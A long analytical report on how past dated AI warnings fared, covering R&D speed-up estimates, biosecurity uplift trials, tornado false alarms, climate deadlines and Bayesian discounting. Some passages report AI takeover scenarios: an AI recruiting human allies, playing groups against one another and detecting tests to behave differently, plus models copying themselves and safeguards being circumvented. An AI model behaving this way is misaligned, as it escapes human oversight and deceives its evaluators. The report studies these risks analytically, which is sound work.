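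The headline estimate of "twice as fast" is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers cannot check part of the case. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

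Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the result to mean that events were several months ahead of *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which looks like the same number. But METR measured all progress, and the scenario's figure leaves out progress from bigger computers. Suppose a share s of progress used to come from research and the rest from computing power that keeps growing as before. If total progress speeds up by a factor of t, and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI has made research faster by a factor of

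1 + 0.8 × (t − 1) / s.

If s is one half, as in Aschenbrenner's trend, METR's figure of 1.9 gives a factor of about 2.4, ahead of the scenario, while the lower figure of 1.4 gives about 1.6, behind it. The measurement therefore doesn't settle whether *AI 2027* is early or late, but it shows that the scenario's central mechanism has probably started to work in at least one company. METR's own staff had expected a smaller speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had published an estimate for the year of only 1.15 to 1.3.

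By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* the same month. An internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company credited the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

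Then on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, because a lab that is running out of easy improvements may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Alternatively, Google may have changed quickly in the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been less careful in an interview than the staff who wrote the October report. With one company at about double speed and another at its usual speed, the doubling is not yet an established fact about the whole industry.

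### Alarms that came early, forecasts that came late

Warnings from 2000 to 2014 that gave dates predicted events too early. Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI by about 2010, and Musk expected serious danger by 2019 or 2024. Since about 2020, most capability forecasts have predicted advances too late, sometimes by decades. The early warnings came from people who were unusually worried about AI, while the forecasts that were too late came mainly from superforecasters, AI researchers and the public. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people worried about AI used to be wrong and are now right.

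Forecasters who worry about AI still tend to predict it too early, but by less than they used to. Seed AI, forecast for 2010, is at least sixteen years overdue. Progress has run at 65–90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, and at that rate, events it forecast 33 months ahead would arrive four to eighteen months late. The newer forecasts also extend measured trends over two or three years, as Anthropic's successful warning about cyberattacks did, whereas forecasters in 1999 had hardly anything to measure. The newer forecasts can still be badly wrong, because there is no data on the step from very good coding agents to superintelligence.

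Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 audit could identify only predictions that were too early. Forecasts of AI test scores can now also be shown to be too late, but a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2060 can't yet be.

### From capability to catastrophe

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics did not necessarily underestimate its danger. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Suppose, as an invented example, that the superforecasters had seen a 20% chance that an AI capable of causing extinction would exist by then. Their estimate would imply that such an AI, once built, had a 1.9% chance of killing everyone. If they became certain it would be built, their risk estimate would rise to 1.9%, still below the experts'. Most of the disagreement would be about what a very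 capable AI would do and whether people could control it, which FrontierMath scores don't measure.

A capability can arrive ahead of schedule and do little damage, at least for a while. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November on the same day as the estimate of doubled speed, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

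If transformative AI arrives earlier, safety work must also start earlier, unless better AI shortens that work, as Karnofsky hoped in 2011. But some options for safety action barely depend on the arrival date. In *AI 2027*, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In their grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A company with a nine-month lead can stop for six months to fix its model and still be ahead when it resumes, but a two-month lead is too short for that. The scenario placed the decision about whether to pause too early, and it also overestimated how long the company could pause without losing its lead.

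## What early warnings cost and what they achieved

If 2027 ends without AGI, many people will remember the year in the title of *AI 2027*, but few will remember Kokotajlo's own median of 2028. People may then pay less attention to the next warning. At least one policy researcher thinks officials had already lost some trust in this way by 2024, over warnings about AI and biological weapons.

### Pathogens and the boy who cried wolf

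After ChatGPT came out, groups worried about frontier AI pushed for strict rules on systems that did not exist yet. To justify such rules, they had to describe future harms vividly. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that this had a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. The groups usually hedged carefully, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage, and people remembered the dire scenarios. Pathogens made an attractive example, and some decision-makers came away far more alarmed than the evidence justified. When tests suggested that current models added little to the danger, advocates who had leaned on the example lost credibility. Leicht feared that officials would disbelieve newer, better-founded warnings as a result.

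He named no official who had stopped listening and cited no poll, so the loss of credibility he described is an insider's impression. His point about the evidence was fair at the time, because a month earlier Anthropic had admitted that its models gave would-be weapon makers little more help than ordinary software and internet searches.

But the models were already improving. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI models first wrote feasible laboratory instructions in late 2024, just when Leicht's article appeared. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published a year later, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recreating a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely",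 a common mistake that confuses odds with probability. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 34%, or 3.4 times as many people.

Writing instructions is also easier than following them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had 153 people with little experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks and let half of them use the best models of summer 2025, with the safety filters off.

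| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems at a computer, average accuracy | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Virology questions, average score | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completing the core laboratory tasks for making a virus | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to rule out a real benefit from AI. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped, while those with it became less convinced that it did.

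This looked reassuring because it suggested that amateurs lack practical skills that no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI tried an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, and neither reports a new trial. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about fifteen years, stresses in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and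 Real-World Risk* (2026) that any such test is far from an estimate of the real risk.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Scientists already have the skills that the novices lacked, so even a perfect result from the laboratory trial would have offered little reassurance about this case.

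The pathogen warnings of 2023 therefore look early rather than baseless. Officials have not visibly stopped listening, either. In 2024 Leicht doubted that two years of advocacy had much improved the chances of a comprehensive safety law by 2028, but three strong bills are now before Congress. He also expected opponents of SB 1047 to return better organised. They did try to override state laws but failed in Congress, and California passed a narrower safety law anyway.

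He can fairly reply that the attack on Hugging Face helped those bills more than the earlier warnings did. He had suggested that advocates wait until the risks were more tangible, and he conceded that this advice is weaker if AI might become very dangerous without causing smaller accidents first. A smaller accident did come first, in 2026, but nobody could have counted on that in 2023.

### False alarms about tornadoes

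Weather services have also worried for decades that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, and researchers have tested this. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. If a few mistakes were enough to make people stop listening, they would have stopped taking shelter long ago.

The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado casualty records. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in places where different shares of warnings had been false alarms, holding other factors constant. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. The study did not observe how people responded to warnings, so the explanation that they ignored them is an inference.

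For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of the storm what they had done. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but most people hadn't noticed the false alarms. Nearly 65% of respondents rated how frequent false alarms were in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and these ratings did not predict who took action. It is hard to see how people can lose trust because of mistakes they are unaware of, and Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about their result.

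A larger study did not find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people acted on warnings. People who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to protect themselves. In contrast, the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing that also covers other hazards, says that frequent false alarms weaken preparation over time, and that agencies can limit the damage by being open about their mistakes.

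Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015) that people's trust in the weather service fell after tornadoes it had failed to warn about, as well as after false alarms. Giving a probability may help with both problems. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which people trusted and followed warnings more when the warnings included a probability.

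So the loss of trust is probably real but smaller than the fable suggests. It could be larger for AI than for tornadoes. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps half an hour, while a company that stops training a model loses money and may lose its lead. People in tornado country have also seen tornadoes, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. And AI companies might gain by telling people that the warnings are exaggerated, while no industry has that incentive with tornado warnings.

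### Extinction and nearer harms

Critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about a catastrophe.

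In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the complaint. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions immediately after a few minutes of reading. Ministers have limited time for AI and charities have limited money, so either could still neglect present harms even if public opinion stayed the same. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test how people respond when they are told that time is running out and the deadline then passes.

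Some campaigners object instead that warnings of extinction don't move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that such warnings had produced no sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. They recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, and tested messages on 1,063 people. Ten months later the public panicked about extinction, but it is too early to say whether that reaction will last.

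### For and against climate deadlines

Climate campaigners have had the most experience with dated warnings. In the 2019 paper discussed at the start of this report, Asayama and colleagues wanted the UN's climate panel to publicly challenge the twelve-year deadline, because campaigners were attributing it to the panel, which had never set it. Asayama and colleagues also feared that the public would turn cynical, but the twelve years run until 2030, so nobody can yet say whether that will happen.

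Deadlines also have benefits. Few people do expensive work without one, and a shared date lets governments, companies and researchers plan for the same year and see who is late. The panel's 2018 report, which gave rise to the slogan about twelve years, also said that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming to 1.5°C. Britain made that year a legal target in June 2019, and many other governments also adopted it as a target.

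The 2050 target is a date to finish by, and a country that gets there in 2053 has still done most of what it promised. "Twelve years to avoid catastrophe" implies that action after the deadline is too late, which gives people a reason to give up once it passes. The red lines campaign will face this problem in four weeks, because it asked governments to act by the end of 2026, before it was too late, and will presumably still want them to act in 2027.

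Anthropic's eighteen-month window worked more like the climate target for 2050. The company listed what it wanted governments to do, so anyone could check in May 2026 which of them had done it, and most of the list was still worth doing. But AI has no agreed equivalent of the temperature record. Climate scientists can say roughly how much a year's delay adds to warming, while estimates of the harm from a year's delay in AI safety vary enormously.

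### OpenAI, founded to make AI safer

A warning can also do harm because people believe it. In December 2015, a year after his five-year warning, Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit with Altman, Sutskever and others. The founders did not want one company to build AGI first and control it, and Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman had emailed Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public through a later lawsuit between the two men. The Singularity Institute's plan of 2000 had used much the same reasoning, but its aim was to get ahead of nanotechnology rather than Google.

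The evidence that OpenAI sped up the race is fairly strong. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers declared an internal emergency. The company announced a rival chatbot in February 2023 and merged its two main AI labs in April. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly promised another $10 billion in early 2023. OpenAI also gave rise to competitors. Former employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All of them said they wanted to make AI safer.

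In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing a critic, but the claim about DeepMind has some support, since DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through a Singularity Institute conference.

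OpenAI's defenders answer that others would have built the technology anyway. DeepMind had been working towards AGI since 2010. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and published it in 2017. Google also had a capable chatbot in 2021 but did not release it to the public. So such systems would almost certainly have been built without OpenAI.

OpenAI could still have determined when the race began. If it brought the race forward by two years, safety researchers lost two years, unless having better models to study made up for it. The company argued in 2023 that an early start was safer because progress would be more gradual while computing power was still scarce, but it later joined the rush to build huge data centres, which makes computing power less scarce. The early release also let the public see what was coming. If Google had kept its chatbots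 private until 2025, legislators would have had to regulate a much stronger system without having practised on a weaker one.

It remains unclear whether OpenAI's founding made a catastrophe more likely, because nobody can observe how the decade would have gone without it. But the belief that an AI race is unavoidable can be self-fulfilling, since everyone who joins for that reason makes the race harder to avoid. Competition is now the main reason companies give for not slowing down alone.

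### What existed when stronger models came

The same years of alarm also produced things that were useful later. Judging by the case of Harel's wheat growers, a warning deserves credit for them only if someone believed it and acted differently because of it.

Whatever one thinks of OpenAI, which Elon Musk co-founded, his alarm about AI also led him to fund safety research. In January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, which funded 37 projects when hardly anyone else paid for such work. Some safety research from those years had mixed effects. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method, intended as safety research, for training an AI from people's judgements of its behaviour. It later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use.

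The British institute is a clearer success. The government set it up in 2023, when the pause letter had helped make fear of AI respectable, and by December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier models. Much of the value of its work comes from how long it has been testing. In its tests of whether models could copy themselves, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested, but it also saw progress. For some dangerous requests, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. If the government had waited for the attack on Hugging Face, it would have had to start hiring in the summer of 2026, with no earlier results for comparison.

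Leicht also considers the safety institutes the great success of the period. They built up expertise, met little resistance and mostly stayed out of party politics. He thinks advocates should have put more effort into the institutes and less into binding laws. This route has political risks too. In 2025, the American institute lost the word "safety" from its name.

The laws achieved less, but they had some value. Safety advocates had pushed for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, and those rules applied before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. When OpenAI's models broke out, California already required companies to report critical safety incidents. The warnings were not the only cause, because a product as successful as ChatGPT would have attracted some regulation anyway. The institutes and the incident reports are harder to explain without people who expected something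 to go wrong.

### When a wrong date can be forgiven

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On this view, people should act on warnings of severe disasters even when those warnings will probably turn out false. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

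In symbols, if a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss D that otherwise has probability p, it is worth taking when

p × D > C.

Suppose a testing institute costs £100 million and would prevent a disaster costing £100 billion. The institute is worth funding if the chance of that disaster is above 0.1%. If the chance is 5%, the government would be right to act on the warning, even though 19 out of 20 such warnings would be false alarms.

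If a warning gives too early a date, the precautions taken in response have to stay useful until the danger comes. A piece of safety research that loses 5% of its usefulness each year as the technology changes keeps about 60% after ten years. If it loses 20% a year, it keeps 11%. The 2011 disagreement between Karnofsky and Tallinn was really about how fast such work loses its usefulness. An early warning is therefore a good reason to train people and set up institutions, but not to write detailed rules for machines nobody has seen.

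Used carelessly, this reasoning would excuse any failed warning. Someone can always claim that a disaster would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it justifies whatever they want done, an argument philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price admits that the objection is reasonable, but replies that people must rely on experts to judge which warnings to take seriously, and that experts do not consider the danger from AI tiny. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. The survey is better evidence that the risk isn't tiny than it is for any particular value of p, since surveys of AI researchers have also been wrong by decades about when AI would be able to do certain things.

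The inequality also leaves out a precaution's possible effects besides preventing the disaster. C should include any lost trust and any extra racing. If the precaution makes the disaster more likely, as OpenAI's critics say its founding did, a larger D weakens the case for the precaution.

Warnings should also be judged by what was said at the time. Someone who gave a 10% chance of disaster by 2020 and asked for a modest research budget has little to apologise for, but someone who said disaster would come by 2020 was wrong and can't later claim to have meant a 10% chance. Schumer's warning about the 2024 elections deserves little criticism, because he said only that AI might discredit them, and a law on fake footage would have been useful in later elections too.

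The Singularity Institute's deadline deserves serious criticism, because the precaution Yudkowsky wanted was to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible, before anyone knew how to make one safe.

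## How far the record should discount the deadlines of late 2026

The people who announced prominent AI deadlines in the autumn of 2026 all thought time was short, as people had been saying for 26 years. None of them wanted superhuman AI to come sooner. An OpenAI executive wanted a national law, the head of the United Nations wanted an international framework, and a safety researcher wanted companies to stop part of their research.

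### What they said

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, who handles OpenAI's relations with governments, wrote on 9 September that policymakers face "a closing window to establish durable safeguards before AI capabilities outpace the institutions" that govern them (Lehane, 2026). Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and said Congress should act before it adjourns. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, which gives that request a deadline, but Lehane did not say when the window would close, only that it was "open, for now".

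It isn't clear what would close the window. The title suggests that politicians may lose interest, which would make this a claim about political opportunity. The sentence about institutions describes a window that closes when AI becomes too capable, whatever politicians want. Lehane compared it to what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls a "defenders window", a limited time in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen important systems before attackers everywhere have equally powerful tools.

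On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, António Guterres asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The same day, he made the easier request that governments "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Neither request is a full window claim, because he didn't say what governments would lose by taking two years. He came closest to one when he said that controlling AI properly would be necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

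Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years, and told the audience that nothing else he would say mattered as much. Wells (2026) also reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance over those three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from people's judgements that was later used in ChatGPT, and he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

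He gave more figures a week later in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He said the risk of a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down. These are arrival claims, and unlike most of the older ones, they come with probabilities.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano also used the interview to call for companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. If a rival stole the algorithms, it could race ahead of a company that later slowed down for safety, so slowing down would no longer help. If superintelligence is twelve months away and the security work has a lead time of twelve months, the latest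 safe start, A − L, is now.

### The earlier cases together

The table applies the same three questions to the main earlier warnings that gave a date or at least a rough period.

| Claim | Date | Type | Danger by then? | Action by then? | Possible afterwards? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2000: build a seed AI before nanoweapons | 2010 | Arrival and lead-time | No | No | Yes | False alarm; missed; premature |
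| Musk, 2014: "something seriously dangerous" | 2019, or 2024 at most | Arrival | No | None requested | – | False alarm |
| Researchers' letter, 2015: autonomous weapons in "years, not decades" | Before about 2035 | Arrival | Probably, from 2020 | No ban yet | Limits on use, yes | Forecast right so far |
| Pause letter, 2023 | At once, for six months | Window | No date given | No | A halt, yes; a halt at GPT-4, no | Missed; partly premature |
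| Schumer, 2023: AI law within "months" | November 2024 for the election danger | Lead-time | No | No | Yes | False alarm; missed |
| Harris and Raskin, 2023: "last human election" | November 2028 | Arrival | Not yet due | None dated | – | Open |
| Guterres and Spoljaric, 2023: treaty on autonomous weapons | End of 2026 | Window | Disputed | No, with four weeks left | Limits on use, yes; a ban before first use, probably not | Missed; partly premature |
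| Anthropic, 2024: targeted AI laws | April 2026 | Political-opportunity | Cyber, yes; biological, unclear | Partly | Yes, but too late to precede AI hacking | Partly met; partly premature |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024, and *AI 2027*, 2025 | About the end of 2027 | Arrival | Not yet due | – | – | Open |
| Red lines campaign, 2025 | End of 2026 | Window and political-opportunity | Partly | No, with four weeks left | For most red lines, yes | Missed; partly premature |

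Six of these warnings included a request with a deadline that has passed or will pass by New Year: the Singularity Institute's plan, the pause letter, Schumer's law, the weapons treaty, Anthropic's laws and the red lines. Nobody has met any of the six requests in full. People can still carry out some version of each one, so all six warnings were wrong if they meant "now or never".

But in four of the six, the chance to act before the danger appeared had gone, or probably gone, by the deadline or soon afterwards. Companies built models stronger than GPT-4, AI hacking arrived before most of the laws, and somebody may have used an autonomous weapon against people as early as 2020. Regulation tends to remain possible after it is too late for prevention. Later claims have also fared better than earlier ones. The claims of 2000 and 2014 were plain false alarms, while most of those since 2023 were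 right about something.

Six cases are too few to estimate a precise rate. If 40% of such warnings were right that the requested action would soon be impossible, six in a row would still be wrong about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). If 25% were right, six in a row would be wrong about 18% of the time. So the record is good evidence that such warnings aren't usually right, but it can't rule out that one in four is.

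The six claims are not independent either. The pause letter and Schumer's plan both followed the release of ChatGPT, and Stuart Russell campaigned against autonomous weapons, advised on the pause letter and signed the call for red lines. If those making the claims shared a mistake, they may have repeated it, and the table would then contain even fewer separate tests than it appears to.

### How much a warning adds

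People who remember the false alarms often conclude that the new warnings are false too. Some invented numbers show why that goes too far.

Suppose that a window really is closing in 10 of 100 situations that look like the present one, and that advocates warn in 90% of those 10 and in 60% of the other 90. They will give 9 correct warnings and 54 mistaken ones. Someone who hears a warning and knows nothing else should therefore put the chance that the window is closing at 9 in 63, or about 14%, which is only slightly higher than the 10% they would have estimated without the warning.

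Now suppose an observer has evidence that appears in 50% of the closing situations and only 5% of the others, which makes it ten times as likely if the window is closing. It will appear in 5 closing situations and 4.5 others, so the chance that the window is closing is 5 in 9.5, or about 53%.

The general rule is to multiply the odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (how often the sign appears if the window is closing ÷ how often it appears if not).

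The old odds are 1 to 9. The warning multiplies them by 1.5, and the evidence multiplies them by 10. Someone who has both reaches odds of 15 to 9, or about 63%, if the two are independent.

If a reader of the table decides that advocates warn 90% of the time whether or not a window is closing, their ratio falls to 1 and the reader should ignore their warnings completely. This is the harshest possible discount, but it lowers the estimate only from 63% to 53%, because the other evidence accounts for most of the rise from 10%. Without that evidence, the estimate would return to 10%, not zero, because a warning that would have come anyway is not evidence of either danger or safety.

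One exception is that if past warners were wrong because they misread a kind of evidence, that kind deserves less weight now. Yudkowsky thought that moving single atoms was a sign that full nanotechnology was near. The demonstrations were real, but scientists would have produced them in 1999 whether nanoweapons were ten years away or a hundred, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. A striking new result likewise supports a close deadline only if it would be less likely with plenty of time left.

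Evidence must also bear on the particular option said to be closing. Christiano cites hundreds of new mathematical results, which make it more likely that very capable AI is near but are little evidence about whether Congress will still be able to pass a law in 2028. He also relies on METR's estimate that progress has sped up at Anthropic, so treating his warning and that estimate as separate evidence partly double-counts it.

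### Twenty-six years without a closure

The 10% starting point was made up. Counting years is one way to get a better one. As far as anyone can tell, the window for making AI safer hasn't closed in any of the 26 years since 2000, but that doesn't make the chance zero, because things that have never happened before sometimes do.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession deals with this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After N years without the event, the chance for the next year is

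1 / (N + 2).

With N = 26 this comes to 1/28, or about 4%. That is a reasonable estimate for someone who knows only the number of quiet years, but people know much more than that about AI.

Tom Davidson tried the same rule on AGI in a 2021 report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Based on 64 years of failure since the Dartmouth conference, the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson found severe problems with this. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, at the time of the conference, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Applied to AI safety, the rule would have given a 50% chance in January 2000 that the window would close that year.

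The answer also depends on when the count starts. Counting from Dartmouth in 1956 gives 70 quiet years and a 1.4% chance for the next year, while counting from ChatGPT gives four quiet years and a 17% chance. There are arguments for each date, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between them.

A worse problem with counting years is that it treats every year as the same kind of test. In 2003 hardly anyone was building anything that could have closed a window, so the window staying open that year is little evidence about 2027. Davidson therefore also ran the calculation using growth in computing power in place of years, so that a period of rapid growth contains many more trials. With his other assumptions kept at their central values, this raised the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. Open Philanthropy's report concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong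 evidence that it is far away.

A past without closures may show little about the risk ahead. Suppose the chance of closure was 5% in 2026 and halved with each year further back, to 2.5% in 2025, 1.25% in 2024 and so on. The chance of no closure in all those years would be about 90%, so the lack of one would be unsurprising. If the risk then doubled again, it would be 10% in 2027, more than twice Laplace's 4%, and we couldn't tell that from the record.

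The count also depends on people noticing when a window closes. If that takes them three years, only the first 23 of the 26 years are known to be quiet, and Laplace's rule gives an 11% chance that the window closed during the last three. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano described how a takeover might go unrecognised. An AI working against a government could recruit human allies and play groups off against one another, and ordinary people might be unable to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, the government or a technology company. Tests might not reveal the problem either, since models can detect tests and behave differently during them.

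Even careful people can give warnings that seem wrong many times in a row. In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a patient who wants to try an untested drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows if it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then laughs at the doctor, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor advised against each dose because its safety was unknown, without predicting that it would kill the patient.

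Alexander was thinking partly of AI, where each generation of models is a larger dose. One reader at Astral Codex Ten asked how many doses the patient must survive before the doctor admits that the drug is harmless. Another complained that warnings about AGI tend to give no date, so nothing could refute them.

A third reader answered with the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen and thinks it equally likely on each of the next 1,000 days. After one quiet day, they should hardly change their mind. After 990, they should be at about 50%, because they originally gave the last ten days about a 1% chance, the same chance they gave to the event never happening. So failed warnings should count for little at first and for a great deal as the predicted range runs out. This works only for people who gave a range, because a warning without one has no date by which it has failed.

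### What it costs to act

Deciding whether to act doesn't require an exact probability. The rule for precautions, p × D > C, also applies to deadlines. Acting now is worthwhile when p, the chance that the window closes before the next good opportunity to act, is greater than C / D, the cost of acting divided by the loss it avoids. If a legislature can just as well pass a law next year, it loses little by waiting. The costs below are again invented, and each step is assumed to avoid a loss of 100.

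| Step | Cost | Worth taking if the chance is above | At 4% | At 14% | At 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and shared tests | 1 | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A halt of several months at a few companies | 10 | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| A worldwide halt for many years | 60 | 60% | No | No | No |

A sceptic who believes the naive 4% estimate and an alarmed reader at 53% would both introduce incident reports. They would disagree about the company halt, so better evidence would be most useful there. The table overstates the case for incident reports, though, because reporting an accident prevents less harm than stopping does. A long worldwide halt might avoid a loss much larger than 100, as its supporters believe.

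Whether a step can be undone matters as much as its price. A government that regrets a reporting rule can repeal it and lose only what it spent. Before taking a step that nobody can undo, people also have to weigh what they could learn by waiting. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 is the extreme case, since a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would have been almost impossible to undo. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a company puts off its security work and its model weights are stolen.

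Most of the United Nations' next steps require little money or time. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written with Costa Rica's technology minister, lists "no regret" actions, which it describes as having no downside: a formal channel between the UN's scientific panel and its diplomats, a common safety baseline built from existing standards, and a fund so that poorer countries can take part. Even a small fund costs money, and diplomats have limited time, but a very small chance that the deadline is real should be enough to justify such steps.

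### Congress, the UN and the companies

Lehane's deadline is the easiest to discount because it is a request to Congress, and past requests of this kind remained open after their deadlines passed. Democrats take over both houses in January, after an election that made strong AI laws more likely, so the political opportunity will probably be at least as good in spring 2027 as it was in September. Waiting still has drawbacks. Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed lapse on 3 January, members must reintroduce them, and the rules in any new law may take many months to come into force.

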